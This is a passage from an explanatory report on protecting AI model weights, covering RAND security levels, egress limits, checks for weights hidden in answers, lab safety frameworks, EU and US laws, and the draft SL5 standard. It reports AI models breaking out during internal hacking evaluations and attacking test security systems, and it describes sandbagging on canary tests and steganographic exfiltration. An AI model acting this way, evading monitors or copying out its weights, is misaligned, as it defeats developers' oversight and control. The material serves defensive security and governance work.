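- **An isolated room.** Researchers have full access on a computer with no outside connection, and no electronic device enters or leaves.

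Seemingly harmless functions can defeat the first design. If a function reports a single weight, for example, a program can call it billions of times and extract them all. Many existing tools for debugging and interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, fit none of the three designs because they give full access.

The limited-output design needs to account for the total output across all accounts. RAND suggests that a researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, with perhaps 50 accounts eligible. Extracting a terabyte through one account would take more than 80 years. An intruder who controlled all 50 would need only 20 months, or five months if the copy were compressed to a quarter of its size.

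Restricted interfaces constrain a model better than the rules about staff do, because they apply to any request, whoever makes it. A model that helps with training could call the approved functions repeatedly without obtaining a file of its weights. But the interface cannot filter ordinary answers by their purpose, so the model could still send a password or a harmful command through it.

### Encryption in use and sealed modules

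Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to run the model. Someone who controls the machine might then read them from memory. Confidential computing, which RAND includes from SL4 up, prevents this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the chip that even the machine's administrator cannot read.

Confidential computing protects weights only if the secure environment generates the decryption key and never releases it. The environment must also run only code that auditors have checked and signed, and that code may output nothing except the model's response. The experts overwhelmingly favoured the technique, although in 2024 the versions for AI chips were immature and did not withstand physical attacks.

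For SL5, RAND went further and proposed a hardware security module that would hold entire models, which does not yet exist. Banks and internet companies already use hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices that hold a secret key and use it on request without revealing it. RAND's version would answer prompts and allow limited further training, but its hardware would have no function for releasing the weights. A model too large to train inside such modules would be trained on an isolated network, and its weights would leave that network only inside a module.

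In 2024 RAND knew of no working example. Large models run across many chips at once, so the modules would have to exchange data quickly without creating a new leak. Designers would also have to prevent someone from reconstructing the weights from many answers or training corrections.

Both techniques would stop a model's commands from reading the weights out of memory, even if the model had taken over the host machine. Neither restricts what the model does with its permitted output. RAND says the module does not prevent abuse of legitimate interfaces, so even a perfectly sealed module would not stop a model from attacking somebody else's server through the tools its developer gave it.

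SL4 also includes a test that resembles self-exfiltration. The developer places a program inside the protected area, and the program repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address. If it ever succeeds, the isolation is flawed. A human team also starts inside the protected area and looks for less obvious routes out.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

A terabyte takes 93 days to transfer at one megabit (a million bits) per second. The time is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed, so a smaller file or a faster connection shortens it.

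| Size of the copy | 100 kilobits per second | 1 megabit per second | 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 terabytes | 12.7 years | 463 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 terabyte | 2.5 years | 93 days | 22 hours |
| 250 gigabytes | 231 days | 23 days | 5.6 hours |
| 62.5 gigabytes | 58 days | 5.8 days | 1.4 hours |

The smaller sizes matter because a thief does not need a perfect copy. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits, but models still work fairly well with four, which shrinks a terabyte of weights to 250 gigabytes. Many models are also divided into "experts", only some of which are used for any given token. RAND warns that even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous abilities, and a quarter of the compressed copy is 62.5 gigabytes. It advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the size in memory.

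RAND's example of a limit for SL4 allows no more than 5% of the weights' size to leave in a year, across all connections combined. For a terabyte of weights, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 13 kilobits per second, far below one megabit per second. At that rate, the full file would take 20 years to leave and the 62.5-gigabyte copy would take 15 months.

The total has to cover every connection because an attacker can use many at once. If 10,000 servers each sent a different slice of a one-terabyte file at one megabit per second, the attacker would have the whole file in 13 minutes.

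The limit on data transfer restricts a model as much as a human thief if it is built into hardware. For example, the developer could connect the protected area through a cable that cannot carry more data than the limit allows. A software limit would fail if the attacker took over the machine that enforces it.

The method fails when a service has to send out a lot of data. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider a one-terabyte model whose answers to users add up to 1,000 gigabytes a day. The connection has to carry about 93 megabits per second on average, or 7,300 times as much as the 5% limit allows. If an attacker could fill that traffic with weights, they could copy the whole model in a day. A cap low enough to prevent this would also cut off customers.

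The experts whom RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about output limits, which some called very useful and cheap and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Both views can be right, depending on the system, because a cluster used only for training rarely needs to send out terabytes of data, but a commercial service does.

### Checking answers for hidden weights

An attacker who controls a server could hide weights in answers that look normal, a technique called steganography. For example, the server might write "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. Rinberg and colleagues proposed detecting this by repeating some of the model's work on a separate, trusted machine.

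The idea relies on how language models generate text. At each position, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software picks one using a random number. The random numbers are generated from a seed, a starting value that the developer can record. A second machine with the same model, prompt and seed should produce the same answer. If the server swapped "big" for "large" in its answer, the two answers would differ.

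Honest repeats also differ a little in practice, because chips round numbers as they calculate and the result can depend on the order of the additions, which varies with the workload. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt with one seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times. At about 95% of the points in the answers, only one next token ever appeared. With a Llama model on the researchers' own machines, the figure was 99.8%.

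The proposed system works in four steps:

1. A server that handles requests records every prompt, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the model over the complete answer and calculates how plausible each token was, allowing for rounding.
4. Staff investigate if implausible tokens build up.

Checking takes less computing time than generating, because the verifier already has the whole answer and can process all its positions at once. The verifier can also check a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1% of messages contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them.

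The check also limits an attacker who takes care to avoid detection. The attacker can hide no data in a token when only one choice is plausible, and only one bit when two are. Without the check, a single token could carry about 16 bits.

Rinberg and colleagues measured how much data an attacker could hide in a model's answers, using four open models, 500 prompts from real conversations and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker could hide less than 0.5% of the data the tokens could otherwise carry. That would make exfiltration at least 200 times slower, so stealing the one-terabyte model in their example would take more than 200 days instead of one. Stealing a copy compressed to a quarter of that size would take about 50 days. The researchers calculated these limits from answers generated without tampering and did not try to smuggle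 data out.

The false alarm rate is unclear. The paper's abstract gives a rate below 1%, but the main text gives 0.01%. In a 500-token answer, 1% would mean about five false alarms, and 0.01% would mean about one in every 20 answers. The lower rate would be much easier for a security team to handle, though the team could also choose to act only on repeated alarms from the same user or machine.

The system works only if the attacker does not control the verification server, alter the records, choose the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will check. Signals outside the text, such as small delays between tokens, need separate defences. An attacker might also find prompts for which many tokens are plausible. The check would need changes to work at companies that speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text.

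For a deceptive model, the method's main limit, given in a footnote, is that it offers no protection if revealing the weights is the model's own intended behaviour. The check tests whether the server faithfully reported the model's output. If that output contains a hidden message, the trusted copy of the model will produce the same words and the answer will pass.

The model would first need to use a tool to bring its weights into its prompt, though, because it cannot read them from within its own calculations. Restricted interfaces are meant to block that step, so the two defences apply at different stages.

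### Where companies stand

Nobody can look up a company's level, because RAND offers its levels as guidance, without inspections or certificates, and companies keep many details of their security secret. In 2024, many of the experts believed that AI developers and other organisations already used many of the measures, especially those from the lower levels. In 2026, RAND wrote that most leading developers "might already be implementing" the measures in the lower levels of its new scale for know-how.

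Some companies also use individual measures from higher levels. Rinberg and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, report that Anthropic limits outgoing data to protect its weights. They present output checking as a step from SL3 towards SL4, and thank a colleague for lessons from putting the scheme into practice. But a company reaches a level only by having all of that level's controls, and attackers can go around a single strong one.

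This evidence suggests that the leading developers have implemented most of the measures in SL1 and SL2 and some from SL3 and SL4. It does not show that any of them fully meets SL3, the lowest level designed to protect against insiders.

### Protecting know-how

In July 2026 RAND extended the five levels to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These techniques are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed for a given result. According to RAND, the computing power needed for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Unlike stolen weights, a stolen technique is of little use without the chips, data and skilled staff to train a model. A thief who has those can use the technique to improve successive models.

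The researchers consulted 20 experts through a workshop and follow-up interviews. They identified 44 attacks in the same nine categories as before. Most came from the earlier list, but six were new:

- drawing secrets out of staff in conversation;
- exploiting former employees;
- watching or listening from outside a building;
- doing so from inside;
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder;
- planting training data that makes a model collect or leak secrets.

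The experts thought even an amateur could carry out some attacks, such as using exposed passwords or exploiting badly configured systems. They were most concerned about people, who may accidentally reveal a technique at a conference or a party.

The insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same five classes of attacker and build on the levels for weights. A company can still protect its weights at SL4 and its techniques at ISL2, for example. RAND's main principle is compartmentalisation, or dividing secrets so that few people know a whole method. ISL1 and ISL2 mostly extend normal company security. ISL3 adds formal classification of secrets, separate network areas and a programme against insider threats. ISL4 and ISL5 could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting and limits on travel, remote work and communication, which would change researchers' daily work.

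Egress limits give know-how almost no protection. A 1,000-word description of a training method is about 48,000 bits, which would pass through the 13-kilobit-per-second limit in under four seconds. A developer has to control who knows the method instead.

Secrets are harder to protect when a model works as a researcher. RAND warns that coding assistants and automated research systems may reveal secrets to unauthorized staff. An assistant that works on every project has access to all of their secret methods, while an engineer on one project may know only one. If the model also tried to help an outsider, or just to preserve a method for its own use, it would have far more secrets to take than most human insiders.

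A developer could give each running copy of the model access to only one project's files. Each copy would then have no more information than the engineers on its project, provided copies could not share information with each other. This does not help if the developer has trained the model on its internal code and documents, because the model may have learned some of the methods in them, and every copy would have that knowledge on every project.

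## What laboratories promised and what laws require, from 2025

RAND's levels are advice, which a company can ignore without breaking a promise. A company makes its promises in its frontier safety framework, a public document that names the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the company will then apply. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies agreed to write such frameworks. Since 2025 the European Union and three American states have passed rules that build on these frameworks, so a company may now answer to a regulator for what its framework says.

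### Anthropic's ASL-3 security

Anthropic first used ASL-3 protection in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company called the step a precaution because it had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but could no longer rule this out.

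The safeguards on using the model blocked little beyond help with those weapons. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls to protect the weights, mainly from skilled attackers without state backing. Two people had to approve access to the weights, staff computers would run only approved software, and limits on outbound data slowed any copying.

Under Anthropic's policy at the time, ASL-3 did not cover attacks by state programmes that target the company specifically, or by about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state. Eight days before the release, Anthropic also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning people who have standing access to the systems that process the weights or can request it. Employees without such access stayed in scope.

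The amendment excluded from ASL-3 the insiders best placed to take the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop an insider, so the two levels are not equivalent even though they share a number. A model that does engineering work on the systems that handle the weights would be more like the excluded insiders than the ones ASL-3 still covers. Anthropic was writing about people, and it can contain its models by other means, but meeting ASL-3 does not mean the weights are safe from the model itself.

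### What triggers stronger security

Anthropic has since made numbered levels less central. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) moved the notes on ASLs to an appendix. The main text covers recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap, regular Risk Reports and governance. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, has the same layout.

The Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. When a model reaches the threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research centre. Anthropic said that missing the goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, but that they were "no hard commitments". One goal was to launch ambitious research projects on security, and by April 2026 Anthropic had launched them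 and set more detailed goals for each. Reaching this threshold therefore triggers more security work and a public account of the risk, whereas the older policy promised a fixed standard. ASL-3 still applies to models that might help make known chemical or biological weapons.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, which are levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm if nobody took precautions. They cover areas such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration of AI research. In the 2025 versions, Google DeepMind recommended security in line with SL2 on RAND's scale for the misuse risks, SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it.

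Version 3.1, from April 2026, raised the standard for misuse to "Security Level 2+". According to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, this is RAND's SL2 with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which prompt an assessment and proportionate precautions before a model reaches a critical level.

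OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and "Critical" if it opens a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

| Ability | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
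| Biology and chemistry | Helps novices make known weapons | Helps experts create a dangerous new threat, or completes the work without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without people |
| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research |

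OpenAI's three High thresholds all call for the same security controls, including strong login checks, access limited by job, approval by several people for changes to critical infrastructure, staff on call at all hours and outside audits. Most resemble RAND's SL2, and approval by several people resembles SL3. But OpenAI doesn't say what class of attacker the controls should stop, and it sets no figures like RAND's limit of 20 people who may copy the weights. An outsider could therefore confirm that OpenAI has each kind of control without knowing how strong it is.

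*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 article in the AI Lab Watch newsletter, made a similar complaint. It described the new framework as an improvement on the old one, particularly because the new one covered misaligned models used inside the company. But it called the safeguards inadequate and pointed out that OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that they worked.

### Controls during development

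A framework that takes effect only at release does little about a model that might attack its developer's own systems. At its High threshold, OpenAI requires security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before outside release. For cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before "large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI justified the rule in 2025 by saying that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get past the sandboxes and monitoring that the company relies on to manage every other risk. However, the rule did not clearly cover tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that its models broke out during internal cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, while running with reduced safeguards so that the company could measure their full ability.

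The requirements are stricter at the Critical threshold. A model that reaches it needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it, and they must withstand both attackers and the model's own misalignment. OpenAI had not yet decided what those safeguards should be in 2025, so the framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had specified controls that would meet a Critical standard.

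OpenAI had to apply this rule in August 2026. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had Critical hacking ability. It introduced stricter controls and paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. It restarted a large training run on August 28. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it rated the model Critical, the first to get that rating, and judged the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release two days later.

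Whether OpenAI kept the promise depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI never halted all development of Astra. If the August controls were the missing standard, it didn't have to, because work that met them could continue. But the company had not written the standard into its framework. On August 18 it promised to revise the framework, and in late September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported that the company was still working on a document to codify its training practices. Treating the August controls as the standard fits the words of the rule, but it also means that OpenAI set the standard during the same weeks in which it decided whether its model had met it, and that outsiders had no earlier text to compare with the result.

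OpenAI published some of the evidence behind its decision. It built a test from the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark and gave models a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Without its production safeguards, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The improvement is large, but a model that recognised the test would also have scored zero, so the result supports the release only to the extent that Astra took the situation to be real.

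Google DeepMind relies on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It reviews one before external launch when a model reaches a relevant critical level. According to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models with advanced skill in AI research, and it applies some security measures during ordinary development, before a model reaches any threshold.

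Anthropic relies mainly on Risk Reports, which it promises to produce every three to six months. A report on a fixed schedule can cover models in internal use, but it does not by itself stop a training run. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request outside review of these reports and to approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic chooses.

### Deception as a trigger

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, deception alone does not trigger stronger security. OpenAI placed it in a "Research Category" called Undermining Safeguards, which also covers a model colluding with the models that monitor it and planting flaws in safety code. Such behaviour triggers a requirement only if the model also reaches High or Critical in one of the three tracked areas. OpenAI must then show that the model's safeguards hold up despite the behaviour.

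OpenAI lists five arguments that a developer might use to show that a misaligned model cannot cause severe harm:

- it lacks the ability to act alone;
- its values are good;
- it reliably follows instructions;
- people and other AI systems would catch it;
- it has no access to the tools or connections it would need.

OpenAI requires at least one of these arguments for each plausible route to harm, but does not say that containment must be among them. A company could rely mainly on the model's good behavior in tests, which is the evidence that deception undermines most.

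For the containment argument, OpenAI suggests a "canary evaluation", in which researchers test the model against a simpler version of the real security controls that is easier to break. If the model cannot break that version, the real controls should hold, and if it can, researchers should have a warning before the danger is serious. The test would mislead them if the model failed on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. To address this, OpenAI suggests either finding a way of testing that overcomes sandbagging or assuming that the model's ability is at the high end of what it might be.

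Google DeepMind came closer to making deception a trigger for stronger security. The 2025 versions of its safety framework included two exploratory levels for "instrumental reasoning". A model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. Google DeepMind proposed automatically monitoring the written reasoning of models at this level. A model reaches the second level when the company cannot rule out that danger even with this monitoring. Google DeepMind had only research plans for the second level, and it did not call for stronger protection of the weights at either level.

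OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets legal requirements, treats the subject most explicitly. It has three tiers for loss of control, and each describes both how well a model works and how well it can deceive. OpenAI (2026) said in its announcement that the older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

| Tier | Work | Deception |
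|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reliable on complex tasks, but below human experts | Deceives in narrow situations when heavily prompted |
| 2 | Roughly equal to an expert on long, complex tasks | Reliably evades many kinds of test, and monitoring of its written reasoning |
| 3 | Better than the best experts on most complex projects, and works alone for long periods | Monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading control |

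OpenAI calls these tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. It calls for caution in uncertain cases, and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. But the document does not connect the tiers to particular security controls. Its security chapter describes one set of measures for every tier, including encryption, limited access and sandboxes with restricted outgoing connections.

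That gap matters most at the third tier, where by definition monitoring can no longer be trusted. A developer would have to rely on barriers that don't depend on detection, such as a physical cap on data leaving the building. OpenAI's framework does not specify which barriers a third-tier model would need. It also covers internal use only in certain cases where a model might get around oversight.

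### Who can relax a promise

Companies write their own frameworks and can change them. Anthropic made its amendment on insiders just before it had to meet the standard. Such an amendment may correct an impractical requirement or relax one the company would otherwise have failed to meet, and the text alone does not show which.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or a designee appoints its members, makes the final decision, and can decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but only after the people responsible for the product have made it.

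OpenAI also allows itself to relax its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, announce the change publicly, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. Anthropic's policy has its own appendix of commitments related to competitors. The rationale for such clauses is that one company's restraint prevents little harm if a similar model is already available elsewhere. This argument is fairly strong for misuse, since a criminal can choose the other model. It is much weaker for containment, because a competitor's poorly guarded model does not make it safer for a company's own model to escape control inside its own cluster.

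### Scoring the frameworks

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compared twelve companies' frameworks with risk management in safety-critical industries. The comparison used 65 criteria in four groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

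Some of the criteria concern containment, which in this study means control over who can get to the model and its weights. The researchers looked for a measurable sign that a model has become more dangerous, paired with a statement of how strong containment must be once that sign appears. An example would be "If the model can automate AI research, its weights must have SL4 protection." A promise such as "If the model is dangerous, we will apply appropriate security" would not count, because nobody could tell whether the company had complied.

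The researchers found that companies generally did not quantify the risk they would accept, state which abilities would make them pause development, or search systematically for risks nobody had thought of. Such a search matters for deceptive models because a capable model may find a route to harm that is not on a list of known dangers.

A low score is good evidence that a framework leaves important decisions open, but weak evidence about a company's actual security, because the researchers graded documents. A company might guard its weights well and publish little, partly because detailed descriptions help attackers, or publish an excellent framework and fail to follow it. The percentages also depend on how the researchers chose and weighted their criteria, and the 52% figure shows that much of the shortfall comes from practices that no AI company had adopted. The scores predate the 2026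 versions of all three companies' documents.

### The European Code of Practice

None of the laws that followed sets graded security levels like RAND's. The European Union comes closest, because it lists specific controls. American state laws mostly require a company to publish its own framework and follow it.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" and to protect the models with adequate cybersecurity. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, while Meta refused.

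Under the Code, a developer first writes a Security Goal, which lists the attackers its controls should stop. These must include insiders and outsiders without state backing, and the developer must consider what its models can do now and will probably be able to do soon. The developer decides whether to add the intelligence services of major states. This choice largely determines how strong the security has to be and corresponds to the choice between RAND's middle and upper levels.

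The Code then lists controls for weights that the developer has not made public:

- a register of every device and place that holds a copy;
- encryption in storage and in transit, with keys kept in secure hardware;
- confidential computing while the weights are in use;
- few people with direct access, and interfaces that limit the rate of output;
- background checks on people who could get access;
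- outside security reviews and simulated attacks.

A developer may replace a listed control with another that achieves the same objective. Some of the controls are demanding by RAND's standards. For example, RAND first lists confidential computing at SL4, though a company needs more than that control to reach SL4.

The Code treats the model itself as a possible attacker, and its measures against insider threats cover "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models". It suggests running models in sandboxes, such as virtual machines, to prevent self-exfiltration, and checking training data for signs of tampering to prevent sabotage of training. OpenAI's governance framework similarly lists sandboxes and restricted outgoing connections under insider threats, alongside staff screening.

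These duties apply throughout a model's life, including development, and end when the developer securely deletes the weights or makes them public. A developer may phase in controls as a model becomes more capable. The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief gains nothing by stealing a worse model, but it makes less sense for a model that might sabotage its developer's work, because a public alternative does not reduce that danger.

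Developers must also report serious incidents. The first report of a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model exfiltrating its own weights, is due within five days. Loss of control is one of four systemic risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

Companies that write a framework for the Code can still differ in how much they reveal. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models, published a sample framework based mainly on the Code. It contains suggested wording for some parts and placeholders for others, so two companies could use this sample and promise quite different levels of security.

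### California's rule on deception

California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a framework.

The framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. It must also cover the risk that a model will get around oversight while the company uses it internally. The law does not set a minimum strength for the protection, so a company that publishes a weak framework and follows it has probably complied with this part of the law. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation if a company doesn't follow its published framework,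 which gives companies some reason to keep their promises modest.

The law counts certain deception as a "critical safety incident", which the developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Three conditions must hold:

1. The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
2. It did so outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour.
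3. The way it did so showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through one of several routes, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

The model that planned to do badly in the chemistry test would not be reportable, because evaluations meant to elicit deception are exempt and the researchers had staged the test to see whether it would deceive them. The OpenAI model that submitted its results to a public contest would be reportable only if it had also deceived the company to get past its controls. A model that altered its logs during ordinary training to hide an attack on the cluster would probably be reportable. A model that deceived its developer during an ordinary test of hacking skill could also be reportable, because such a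 test is not meant to elicit deception.

The third condition leaves the most room for judgement. A company that finds one small deception in millions of training attempts might decide that it shows little about the risk of catastrophe and never report it to regulators. Without that condition, though, companies might report thousands of minor cases. The 15 days begin only when the developer discovers the incident, which may be long after a successful deception.

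California sets a higher threshold than Europe for reporting other incidents. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. Under the European Code, a model that copied out its own weights could require a report within five days even if nobody was hurt. But California has a shorter deadline for emergencies. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

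### New York's deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (2026), from the trade publication The Paypers, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation.

The difference between 72 hours and 15 days matters when a model has reached someone else's systems. The model's developer may be the only one who knows what it did, and the owner of those systems needs that information to close the breach. A shorter deadline also means less complete reports. Three days may be enough to establish which systems a model accessed but not whether it meant to deceive anyone, so a company that waits until it is certain about motive could miss New York's deadline.

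Illinois adds a check on whether companies follow their frameworks. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the state's Senate Bill 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The law takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. An auditor can examine access records and test a sandbox, which readers of a published framework cannot do. But if a company's framework promises no particular containment for deceptive models, an audit against that framework cannot check whether the company contains them adequately.

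### The White House Accord

Federal policy relies on voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

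Companies must choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, so they will choose before anyone knows what the auditors must check. The standards could set the first common minimum for containment in the United States if they specify which attackers controls must stop, or require particular barriers around models in training. But if they only call for suitable controls at each company, they will add little to what California already requires.

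In its policy paper on cyber defence, OpenAI asked governments to require developers, and the firms that host and use their models, to secure the systems they control.

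## The SL5 standard and how AI levels compare with existing security frameworks

Government agencies and large companies follow detailed computer security rules, most of which predate today's AI models. The draft SL5 standard adapts the main American set of these rules to AI development. Comparing the two shows which existing controls would also restrain a deceptive model and which work only on people.

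### What the draft SL5 standard protects

The SL5 Task Force, a project of the non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. The draft draws on workshops with security staff from AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. Its acknowledgements list OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, with a disclaimer that contributors may not endorse all of it.

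The assumed attacker is the one RAND set for SL5, a top-priority operation by a major state. Thiergart and colleagues apply this to a company that is close to fully automating AI research. They expect such a company's models to be worth more for doing research than as products for customers. That makes it more practical to take the drastic step of keeping the network where the company trains and uses these models disconnected from all outside networks.

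RAND's levels for weights deal with theft. The draft SL5 standard also protects research and software that would help a rival build a similar model. It covers the data that goes into a model, because an attacker could corrupt it, and the model's outputs, because a rival could use them to train an imitation. All of these have to stay secret, unaltered and available, so the standard is meant to stop sabotage as well as theft.

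### Why it starts with buildings, chips and staff

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to implement it within six months of deciding to. No company can build a shielded building or design a new chip in six months, so version 0.1 of the standard covers only the work that must begin years ahead.

Machines and people with access to protected information would work in "Red Zones", which have unbroken walls, floors and ceilings, and shielding that stops radio signals from leaving. Staff would enter through a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors, and leave wireless devices outside.

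The AI chips inside a weight enclave would have to block even their host computer from accessing their memory, and run only code with a valid signature. Chip makers must include these features in a design before they send it to the factory. According to the draft, Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host's processor for part of this protection, and makers of commercial chips don't claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks.

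Vetting also takes time to set up. The company would recheck staff in the lowest of its five tiers every 18 months and those in the highest every 13 months. Only people in the highest tier could enter a Red Zone without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times.

The draft has 43 controls in 10 families. Fourteen of the controls deal with buying equipment and checking suppliers, and eleven with networks and communications. The others cover software integrity, access, buildings, staff and a few smaller subjects. The draft is far from a complete checklist for SL5 because it leaves out basic controls such as least privilege and system monitoring, which a company would take from existing government standards.

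The timetable may still be too slow. The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at AI companies does not reach SL5, and that on the default path AI will probably automate AI research before companies get there. In that case, the models that most need SL5 protection will exist before the buildings meant to provide it.

### What the draft does about a misaligned model

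Although Thiergart and colleagues count a misaligned model as an insider threat, none of the 43 controls is designed specifically for it. Several of those meant for spies would restrain it anyway:

- Only tested and signed code may run inside a weight enclave, and nobody may write and run code there interactively.
- The company backs up the hardware cap on outgoing data by looking for messages hidden in permitted traffic.
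- Two people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or on the keys that protect them.
- Metal enclosures shield the racks of chips, partly because an advanced model might send signals by varying its hardware's electromagnetic emissions. This is a modern version of Yampolskiy's cooling fan.

Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network, so any transfer above the cap on outgoing data has to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

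The draft defers controls that depend on the model's aims or honesty. None of its current controls covers testing a model for misalignment, monitoring its behavior within its permitted environment, or deciding when to shut it down. A prototype website, the *SL5 Control Catalog*, suggests that a later version might address these through "AI as Insider Threat", an optional set of extra controls listed beside another for companies that distrust their builders. If the final standard keeps these controls optional, a company could meet the baseline version of SL5 without planning for a hostile model.

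Some measures against spies could also make deception harder to detect. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave. Developers who want to check that reasoning for deception would have to run their monitoring software inside the enclave, where it would need to pass the same tests as other code. The draft also suggests letting the most capable model send out only broad plans for weaker models to carry out. The most capable model would then interact directly with fewer systems, though the weaker models would still be following its plans.

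### The government standards underneath

The SL5 draft is a control overlay, a list of changes and additions that adapts a general catalogue of controls to one use. The catalogue is SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. It covers threats including hostile attacks, human errors, natural disasters and foreign intelligence services.

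Each control has a code. AC-4, for example, is the fourth control in the access control family, and AC-4(15) is an optional extension of it. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. AC-4 requires rules about where information may flow, but the organisation has to write them. The SL5 draft fills in that blank by requiring all data from outside to wait in a separate staging area until it has passed screening for attacks on AI models.

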